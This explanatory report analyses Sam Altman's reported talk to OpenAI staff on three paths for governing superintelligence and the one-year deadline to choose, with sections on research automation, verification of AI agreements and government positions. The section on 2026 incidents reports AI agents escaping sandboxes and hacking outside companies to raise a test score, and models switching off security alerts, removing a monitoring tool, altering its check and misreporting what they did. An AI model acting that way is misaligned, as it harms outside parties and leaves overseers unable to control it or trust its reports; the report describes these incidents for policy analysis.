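# Altman's one-year deadline for OpenAI to choose between an international AI agency, a merger of labs, or neither

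## What did Altman tell OpenAI's staff, and how is it known?

OpenAI is an American AI company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It is one of a small number of frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Under a structure adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the business by appointing its directors. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

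In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to staff about who should control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He described three arrangements that people in the industry had discussed. An international agency could enforce safety standards on the leading labs, those labs could merge, or one company could get so far ahead that it shuts out the rest. He reportedly added that OpenAI has to decide within the next year which of these to push for.

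Public knowledge of the talk comes from one article, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati published on 19 October 2026. They relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting, according to a retelling on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, keeps the full article behind a paywall but offers a free summary. According to the summary, Altman spoke to employees "last week", which means between 12 and 18 October, since the article came out on a Monday. The summary also reports that he presented three proposals as ones the industry has discussed, but it breaks off as it starts to describe the first.

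Most of the detail in circulation comes from retellings. The fullest is *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, by 龙, a reporter at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Sina ran a livelier one by the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). The News International published a short English version, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). All three draw on the same article, so their agreement is evidence of what Palazzolo and Efrati wrote, but not further evidence of what Altman said.

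### The three paths

Under the agency option, an international organization would enforce safety standards on frontier AI. Altman based the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects countries' nuclear facilities. According to Wallstreetcn's 龙, the plan would need the cooperation of every country that develops frontier models. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had argued for something similar in a 2023 essay. Huxiu points out that Altman did not make clear in the talk whether inspectors could enter a lab, examine unreleased models or make a company hold back a release.

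Altman called the merger path the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, who about a decade ago proposed an international AI laboratory similar to CERN. In Altman's version, the main AI companies would either merge fully or do their frontier research through a joint institution, which would supply new models to participating countries. Only the joint institution could leave the companies as separate businesses. According to Huxiu, neither Google nor Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has agreed to a merger.

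Altman called the single-company path the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who once described burning all GPUs as an illustration, not a proposal. GPUs are the chips on which labs train and run their models. The path begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The first company to get there uses the resulting wealth to cut every other developer off from computing power, or "melts everyone else's GPUs", as The Information's headline put it. According to Sina, one insider told the reporters that staff took the name "Eliezer plan" as a dig at Anthropic.

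Altman told staff that he had included this path for completeness. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News International, which quotes him in English. Wallstreetcn's 龙 and Sina carry the same remark in Chinese. He objected that this path would put advanced AI under one company's control.

### Altman's leaning, and the condition attached to it

The evidence that Altman favoured the agency is weaker than some of the coverage suggests. Sina reports that two people with knowledge of the talk said he seemed to favour it. The body of the Wallstreetcn article says he was inclined towards it, but its summary says he explicitly backed it. Sina's cautious wording is probably the closest to the original, because it presents the preference as the impression of those two people. The accounts quote Altman on the single-company path, but none quotes him endorsing the agency.

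Altman told staff that he wanted humans to stay in control of the technology and power in the industry not to become too concentrated, according to Wallstreetcn's 龙. The single-company path plainly conflicts with his second aim. A merger is also hard to reconcile with that aim because, as Sina argues, it too would leave only one maker of the strongest models. An agency that inspects several competing labs would avoid this problem, though it would give its inspectors a good deal of power.

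Altman then added the caveat that the agency and the merger both need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and that OpenAI cannot give ground to its competitors in the meantime. The accounts agree in substance. The News International says OpenAI cannot "afford to lose ground", and Wallstreetcn's 龙 quotes an equivalent Chinese phrase, with the qualifier "at present" just outside the quotation marks.

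The condition is consistent with what Altman had reportedly told staff a month earlier. On 11 September Bloomberg reported, in a story picked up in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), that he had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down together with other leading labs. Neither this report nor the one about his October remarks describes an offer to slow down alone while OpenAI decides.

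### The one-year deadline

The deadline is the least well documented part of the talk. The free summary of the original article and The News International's account do not mention it. Two of the Chinese accounts include it, but only as a paraphrase, without the quotation marks they use for other phrases from the talk. Wallstreetcn writes that OpenAI "needs to decide" within the coming year which path to push for. The body of Huxiu's article says OpenAI "must" decide within a year, but the summary above it says Altman only "hopes" to settle on a direction in that time. No English version of Altman's words on this point seems to have circulated outside the paywall.

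Altman is reported as saying either that OpenAI needs to decide within a year or that he hoped to have a decision by then. The first wording is more likely to be right, because it appears in the body of both articles, while the second appears only in a summary. The difference matters if OpenAI misses the date. Letting the year run out would go against Altman's own judgement of how much time the company has if he said it needs to decide, but a delay would mean very little if he only expressed a hope.

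One year from the talk is about mid-October 2027. That date is an inference, since the accounts don't give a calendar date, and Altman may not have had a particular week in mind when he told staff "within the next year".

As reported, the deadline is for OpenAI to decide what to push for. Both accounts use the Chinese verb 推动, which can mean arguing for something or working to bring it about, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would only campaign for a path or start to build it. In either case, OpenAI cannot force governments to create an agency or rival labs to merge. It could choose the agency by the deadline and still not see one for many years, or ever.

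The accounts mention no promise to announce the decision, no penalty for missing the deadline, and nobody outside the company who could enforce it. It is also unclear who would decide. Altman might regard the choice as his own, but a merger at least would have to go to the directors, whom the Foundation appoints. Huxiu notes that the talk was not a formal strategy document, and Altman is free to revise what he told staff in October.

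It is also unclear whether "neither" counts as an answer. Altman reportedly spoke of deciding *which* path to push for, and he had already rejected the single-company path, which leaves the agency and the merger. But a company that cannot make concessions and cannot get others to coordinate may keep competing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had chosen to do so or had failed to decide.

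### What the retellings added

Some of the most quoted details may not come from Altman. The word "endgames" is from The Information's headline. The summary below it is much less dramatic, describing the paths as "proposals" for developing AI safely.

The News International says the agency would audit models before release and carry out independent verification across all frontier labs. Wallstreetcn's account of the talk mentions neither task. The 2023 essay does mention audits, so The News International may have taken that detail from there. Its article also says Altman believes a merger could prevent an uncoordinated arms race, but the Chinese accounts do not report him saying this.

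Huxiu adds that labs could continue their research, with inspection beginning once a model reached a certain level of capability. It introduces this with a phrase meaning "following this line of thought", which suggests extrapolation, and the 2023 essay contains a similar idea. Huxiu also calls OpenAI's position a paradox, in which the company must keep racing for superintelligence today to develop it safely later. Altman may well believe something like that, but the sentence is Huxiu's commentary and goes further than his reported remark about competitors.

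Sina's article opens by naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would merge, while Wallstreetcn's 龙 refers only to "the main AI companies". It also says the merged institution alone would decide when to release a model, which countries receive it and when to stop. That is a reasonable deduction about a body with no rivals, but nobody attributes it to Altman.

The accounts also differ on smaller facts. Sina calls the occasion an all-hands meeting and Huxiu calls it an internal staff meeting, while the original summary says Altman told "employees" and does not describe the setting. Sina reports that Altman complained at the meeting about having too few workable ideas for a "speed limit" on AI, while Huxiu reports that he had made that complaint to staff before. The three paths are essentially the same in every version, so these discrepancies do not cast doubt on them. The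 article's own topic tags, which include the IAEA, Yudkowsky and recursive self-improvement, also match those paths.

### Has OpenAI confirmed the report?

Neither Wallstreetcn's 龙 nor The News International carries a comment from OpenAI or Altman on the report. This is only weak evidence that they didn't comment, since the company may have responded to the original reporters or elsewhere. The Information repeated the central claim in a follow-up newsletter, *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which again describes Altman walking employees through three proposals. The outlet stood by its story, but the newsletter is not independent corroboration. The newsletter is sceptical about the whole effort and predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a pace.

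The reported leaning is plausible given OpenAI's public position. In its June 2026 statement *built for broad benefit*, the company wrote that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when needed. This is close to the agency path, but a body that helps coordinate is weaker than one that inspects labs and enforces standards, and "ultimately" sets no date. If the account of the October talk is accurate, the one-year deadline was the new element.

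Ten days after the article appeared, the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026) published John Collison's interview with Altman, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. The title fits his rejection of the single-company path, but the two positions differ because one company could run many superintelligent systems and several companies could share one. The published chapter list runs from software vulnerabilities to the pricing of AI output and has no entry for the talk or the deadline.

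On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more substantial public statement, calling on AI labs to agree how far beyond human ability their systems may go, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The statement addresses the same problem Altman had raised with staff six weeks earlier. We cannot infer from it which path OpenAI will back, because labs could agree on such limits without creating an agency or merging. By early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced a choice.

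## Why a year, and what else is due within it?

Neither 龙 nor Huxiu reports Altman giving a reason for the one-year deadline. The most likely explanation is OpenAI's timetable for automating AI research, which would make the choice harder to act on after early 2028. Safety incidents and pressure from staff had also made the subject difficult to avoid by October, but they don't explain why the deadline is one year.

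### OpenAI's timetable for automating research

In October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a livestream that OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

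The March 2028 target matters because all three of Altman's paths address what happens once AI does most AI research. A lab that reaches that point well ahead of the others would have less reason to accept inspectors or to merge with companies it is leaving behind. Anyone who wants an agency or a merger should therefore want the labs committed before then. Altman's year ends about five months before March 2028, which fits this reasoning, although nobody reports him making the connection. Five months is also very little time to set up an institution. The timetable is a good reason to choose soon, and arguably well before October 2027.

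OpenAI has since changed how it describes the 2028 target. Its June 2026 statement said that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem" with its own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) treats this as a retreat from full autonomy and leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", which returns to the original term "researcher" and the original date but keeps the human supervisor. OpenAI seems to have kept its schedule while giving up some of the autonomy it first described.

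The same June statement includes a vaguer forecast that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years", which could easily mean 2029 or later. A one-year deadline is harder to explain if Altman was working from this forecast rather than the March 2028 target.

OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest that automation is far along in some respects but not in others. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Kahn describes the figure as three days of research *output*, but OpenAI was measuring effort, and agents can put a great deal of effort into work that leads nowhere. The median researcher was spending more than $600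 a day on computing for agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

People were still directing much of the work. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once, and researchers rarely left high-level planning to the agents. OpenAI also conceded that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

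### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. He then told a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that by September he was calling the breach the company's biggest wake-up call.

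Early in September it emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it, Kahn reports. OpenAI paused training again later that month, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. In the first week of October, days before Altman's talk, two of its models weakened safety monitoring while helping staff with routine software work, according to Huxiu. One switched off automatic security alerts. The other removed a monitoring tool, altered the test that checked for the tool, and then gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI said it had no satisfactory explanation. 龙 lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the other companies whose models had broken into or damaged computer systems.

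In an essay published in September, Pachocki concluded from all this that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards, and he wanted auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce such standards. The company's most senior scientist was therefore fairly close to endorsing the agency path about a month before the talk.

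The incidents probably explain why Altman raised the subject with staff when he did, but they don't explain the length of the deadline well. OpenAI responded to the July and September escapes by stopping work, without waiting for a decision about world governance, and a year would be a slow response to agents that were already escaping.

### Pressure from staff

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might need more time, but every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone together.

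The signatories' only request was that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces the full letter, which is a few paragraphs long, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026). The signatories wanted the option to slow down later and, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, did not ask anyone to slow down now.

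The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 of the signatories were anonymous. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison later put it at 1,324.

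About 3% of OpenAI's workforce signed the statement, compared with nearly 10% of Anthropic's, according to an estimate reprinted by thezvi that uses LinkedIn for staff numbers. OpenAI's signatories included Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain, so the statement had support among the company's senior leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

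The statement put limited pressure on Altman to choose, because its request was addressed to Washington rather than OpenAI's management and set no date. It also didn't favour any of the three paths, since tools for verifying what a lab is training would be essential to an agency but just as useful to rival labs that agreed a common pace without one.

The OpenAI employees who added comments disagreed about the urgency. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, did not know "whether or when" a deliberate slowdown might be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Jason Wolfe, a member of the technical staff, wanted work on international verification to begin at once. Wolfe wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, plausible within two years. That would be by mid-2028, close to OpenAI's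 own target for an automated researcher.

OpenAI also faced less public tension after dismissing three employees who worked on safety, saying they had improperly shared information with outside organizations. According to 龙, some of their colleagues then privately questioned the company's commitment to safety. Telling staff that a decision was coming may have been partly an attempt to reassure them, though this is a guess.

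### The calendar to March 2028

Several events that could affect the choice fall within Altman's year, but two of the most important come just after it.

| Date | Event | Relative to the deadline | How firm is the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 October 2026 | Altman's talk to staff | Start of the year | Reported to the week |
| 15 December 2026 | Anthropic's policy proposal on independent evaluators working inside labs | Before | Anthropic's own target |
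| End of 2026 or early 2027 | Launch of an industry standards body by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Before | A plan, with disputes outstanding |
| 15 January 2027 | Anthropic's policy proposal on the pace of AI development | Before | Anthropic's own target, with a way out |
| 2027, possibly the first half | OpenAI's IPO | Probably before | No date announced |
| Mid-October 2027 | End of Altman's year | The deadline | Inferred from the talk |
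| November 2027 | G20 summit under Britain's presidency | About a month after | Scheduled |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | About five months after | OpenAI's own target |

The dates around the turn of the year come from Huxiu, and 龙 gives the same timing for the standards body. These events should help OpenAI choose. If the three companies cannot agree on who tests models for a body they are founding voluntarily, an agency with powers over all of them will look much further off. Anthropic's January proposal may show how far OpenAI's closest rival would go on pace, but Anthropic has left itself the option of publishing an explanation instead.

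The IPO has the least certain date. Business Today's *OpenAI may delay IPO to 2027* (2026) relays a New York Times report from June that the company was considering waiting until 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation. Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026) reports that Altman said in late September that he had no timeline. A listing in the first half of 2027 would come before the deadline, so OpenAI might sell shares before it had decided. A delay of a few months could put the listing and the decision in the same quarter.

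The G20 summit is a weak reason for an October deadline. OpenAI could arrive with a position, but officials negotiate most of what leaders sign at such meetings over the preceding months. If OpenAI settled on the agency path in mid-October, it would be late to influence the text. To use the summit, it needs to choose by the spring or early summer.

### Does anything force a decision by October 2027?

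No outside event is known to require OpenAI to choose within a year. Anthropic's dates bind only Anthropic, the standards body is voluntary, and neither the G20 nor any government has asked OpenAI to pick a path by then. The Information noted that the talk came as the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. That system may well change what OpenAI can usefully push for, but there is no sign that it requires OpenAI to choose between an agency and a merger. OpenAI appears to have set the deadline itself, so its record with such commitments is the best available guide to how seriously to take this one.

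The most recent example is the research intern. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal "according to our measurements", and Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference on 29 September. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The usage figures make the claim plausible, but OpenAI chose the definition and took the measurements itself, and "under human direction" could include a good deal of human help.

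The superalignment pledge of July 2023 went much worse. OpenAI created a team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received the promised share. On that evidence, OpenAI broke the pledge within a year. Leike now works at Anthropic and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The four years would have ended in July 2027, three months before Altman's new deadline, and Pachocki's September essay leaves little doubt that the problem remains unsolved.

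Two cases are not much of a record, but the difference between them may be relevant here. The intern goal matched what OpenAI already wanted to do, since a system that speeds up research also helps it compete. The superalignment pledge required it to take scarce computing power away from other work. Altman's deadline could resemble either one, depending on what "push for" turns out to mean. Announcing support for an international agency would require little of OpenAI, which has been saying something similar since 2023. Pushing for one in a way that gave ground to competitors would be a major sacrifice, and Altman told staff in the same talk that OpenAI could not let that happen.

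## What would it take to back an international agency?

OpenAI could endorse an international agency at any time, but to back one that could do the job Altman described, it would have to let outsiders examine its unreleased models and stop training if they told it to. It would also need governments to create the agency, and the United States is publicly opposed.

### How would the agency work?

The fullest design OpenAI has offered for an agency is still *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short essay by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. It proposes an international authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether labs comply with safety standards, limit how widely a lab deploys a model and set the level of security around it. The essay covers all these powers in one sentence, so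 most of the practical detail has to come from research on verifying AI agreements.

The agency would first need to decide which projects to cover. Computing power is the easier measure, because a lab knows roughly how many calculations a training run will take before it starts. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A compute threshold goes out of date, though, as better methods get the same capability from fewer calculations. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but a lab can only measure it once there is a model to test.

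Automated research makes the threshold harder to set. A lab could keep every training run under the limit and use most of its chips to run research agents, which is how recursive self-improvement would probably begin. An agency meant to govern that process would have to count the computing power labs use to run models as well as to train them.

Labs above the threshold would then declare their large training runs in advance. The 2023 essay doesn't mention declarations, but inspectors would need something to check. Huxiu, extending Altman's idea, writes that a regulator would have to know what kind of model a developer is training, what dangerous capabilities the model might have, and whether the developer has really put safeguards in place. A useful declaration would probably also list the data centres, the number of chips and the planned computation.

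Inspectors would check that the chips did what the lab declared and that the resulting model was safe enough. Yonadav Shavit worked out a method for the first task in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The lab would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run and compare the results with the fingerprints. A frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so inspectors could catch an undeclared run by examining a fairly small random sample of chips.

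The agents that escaped in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. An agency that looked at models only before their public release would not have been watching those evaluations.

An agency could catch labs that declare nothing by tracking chips and energy. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre big enough for frontier training draws so much power that it is hard to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centres. Some, such as remote sensing and energy monitoring, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others depend on access to its sites or on rules about the chips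 themselves. The remote methods can show that a large data centre exists but reveal little about what it is computing, so inspectors would mainly use them to decide where to ask for access.

The last step is the power to delay or stop a project, which the 2023 design covered only in part. The authority could restrict deployment, but it had no stated power to halt a training run. A separate proposal from the same authors came closest. Labs would agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, and the new organization would back the agreement.

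The IAEA can't shut anything down either. Its board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency built the same way could never stop an American or Chinese lab if that lab's government objected, so in practice a binding order would have to come from a national government under its own law. The US government has shown that it can act quickly. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

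Research on verification is more encouraging about the long run than about the next year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues concluded that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI using six largely independent layers. One consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers warned that some of the technology did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it. An agency could start soon with the layers that rely on people, which need no new hardware, but rival governments might not trust those alone.

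### What has OpenAI asked for since 2023?

According to the 2023 essay, the world would probably need such an authority "eventually". Companies would first adopt parts of its future rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into law. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. Models well below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The essay doesn't give a number for the threshold, or say who would run the agency, who would fund it, or what would happen to a country that refused to join.

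By November 2025, OpenAI's recommendations no longer included an international agency. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for frontier labs to agree on safety principles and share what they learn about new risks, which OpenAI compared to the way societies developed building codes. If superintelligence arrived unusually fast, OpenAI expected to work closely with agencies of several countries, including their AI safety institutes. It said the world might have to decide whether to slow the whole field, but proposed no body to make that decision.

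The idea returned in 2026, when Altman proposed a body similar to the IAEA at a February summit in New Delhi, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In April, Altman (2026) predicted in *Our principles* that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". A month later, OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The company's June statement again called for an international organization but did not specify a threshold, inspectors or any binding power.

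In a July op-ed for the Financial Times, Altman gave his clearest explanation of why anyone would join an international agency. SiliconANGLE reports that he proposed a US-led forum to set standards and analyse risks impartially. It would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Members would presumably lose access if they broke the rules. That threat would have some influence on countries that buy their AI from American labs, but much less on China, which can build its own.

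In September OpenAI wrote more about standards and less about an institution. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Lehane also argued that the United States must first establish credible standards at home if it is going to lead abroad.

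On 21 September, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposed a mechanism to connect national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. The work would go through AI safety institutes around the world and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026).

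Altman addressed the UN Security Council two days later. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that they will stay under human control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments and technical experts. The accounts of the speech don't mention inspectors, or a body that would judge whether a company's case was strong enough.

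| Text | What would coordinate the labs? | Inspection | Power to slow or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | An authority like the IAEA | Yes, with audits | Over deployment; a yearly limit on capability growth is a separate idea |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | The labs themselves, and national agencies | None proposed | None proposed |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | An international organization | None specified | It would make slowing possible; no binding power specified |
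| Altman's op-ed, July 2026, in SiliconANGLE | A US-led forum | Expert analysis; no right of entry reported | Access to technology for those who follow the rules |
| Lehane, 9 September 2026 | Compatible national approaches | Independent assessment under US law | Shared criteria for slowing or stopping |
| UN speech, 23 September 2026, in Stanciuc | Common international standards | Countries could verify compliance | None reported |

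OpenAI now talks more willingly about stopping, but it has become less specific about who could order it to stop. The agency Altman reportedly favoured in October therefore goes further than anything he reportedly asked of the Security Council three weeks earlier.

Altman's speech also complicates his October caveat about not losing ground to competitors. He told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both statements can be true if OpenAI would slow down for a specific danger but not just to make an agreement more likely. ABC News also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week before the speech.

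### What would OpenAI have to accept?

Inspectors would need to test OpenAI's unreleased models with the safeguards off and see how the company's own staff and agents were using them. Much of the relevant material already exists, and an agency could ask for it. Lehane writes that for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, the company monitors complete records of the model's activity, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

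In August 2024, OpenAI agreed to give the US government's AI safety institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before release. An international agency would probably want access earlier, and some of its inspectors would be foreign nationals. Inspectors would learn about OpenAI's methods and schedule, and each person with access would add to the risk of a leak or theft. The US government might well object to this access before OpenAI did. The IAEA lets countries refuse individual inspectors, and the US government would surely want the same right.

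Giving an agency binding power to halt training would be a bigger concession. OpenAI already promises to stop when a risk is unacceptable, but it makes that judgement itself. Under the agency, it might have to pause training a model it believed was safe while a lab outside the agreement continued. If the rules also covered automated research, the agency could limit how OpenAI uses its own agents, which are a large part of its plan to stay ahead.

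OpenAI's proposals for American law suggest some reluctance to give an agency power over its work. Its June blueprint, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's detailed critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment. If OpenAI would not give a domestic evaluator that power, it seems unlikely to let an international one stop its training. Lehane's September text is closer to accepting such a power, since it asks governments to set shared safety bars for slowing or stopping. OpenAI has also promised concrete proposals for pacing the frontier "soon".

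### How far does the IAEA comparison hold?

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Its statute came into force in July 1957, more than three and a half years later. At that pace, an AI agency formally proposed in the week of Altman's talk would open in mid-2030. If a government instead proposed it at OpenAI's deadline, it would open in mid-2031. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher before either date, by March 2028.

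Even those dates understate how long it took, because the IAEA could inspect very little in 1957. Countries without nuclear weapons began to accept inspection of all their nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Inspectors gained broader rights to look for undeclared activity only from 1997, after they had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. A year is enough for OpenAI to choose a position, and perhaps for a few labs to try voluntary inspections, but negotiating a treaty and building an inspectorate in that time is not realistic.

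Altman's use of the IAEA as a model is reasonable in one respect. The United States and the Soviet Union created it together while both were building up their arsenals, so rivalry alone does not rule out a joint institution. Eisenhower also offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for safeguards, which resembles the bargain in Altman's July op-ed.

The comparison is much weaker when it comes to what inspectors would check. Enriched uranium is scarce and can be weighed, while a trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary chatbot. SiliconANGLE notes that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

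The agency's task would also differ from the IAEA's. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert material from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA also publishes reactor safety standards, but countries are mostly free to decide whether to follow them. Altman invokes the IAEA, but he wants an agency that enforces safety standards, which the IAEA largely does not do.

Perhaps the most serious difference is who would submit to inspection. The IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. An AI agency that similarly exempted the leaders would leave out the United States and China, and so nearly every frontier lab. To cover those labs, an agency would have to start with two of the countries that were hardest to bind under the nuclear system.

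### Where do governments stand?

The United States opposes a new international authority. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI and that he would not stifle something he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to ABC News. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

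Trump's tone softened somewhat in the autumn. In early November Reuters quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". An agency with the power to halt training would be hard to reconcile with either remark.

Washington has been more open to direct talks with Beijing. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed setting up a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, Curi reports. Axios later reported that the two governments had announced the dialogue and a channel for incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.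 Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

Notification is a useful beginning, and governments could set it up within a year. But it lets each country decide what to report, so it demands much less than letting foreign inspectors into a lab. An agreement between two governments also might not lead to an agency.

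China supports international governance in principle but objects to American leadership of it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. The plan was mainly about sharing the technology, helping developing countries and coordinating rules, rather than inspecting labs. At the Security Council, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, defended each country's right to choose its own AI, warned against exclusive technology blocs and promoted open-source models, according to ABC News.

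OpenAI's US-led forum looks very much like what Fu was warning against. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reposts an article on whether Beijing would trust Washington to define global standards, and nothing Fu told the Council suggests that it would. China's support for open models also raises a practical difficulty, because no agency can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Inspectors would therefore need to act before publication.

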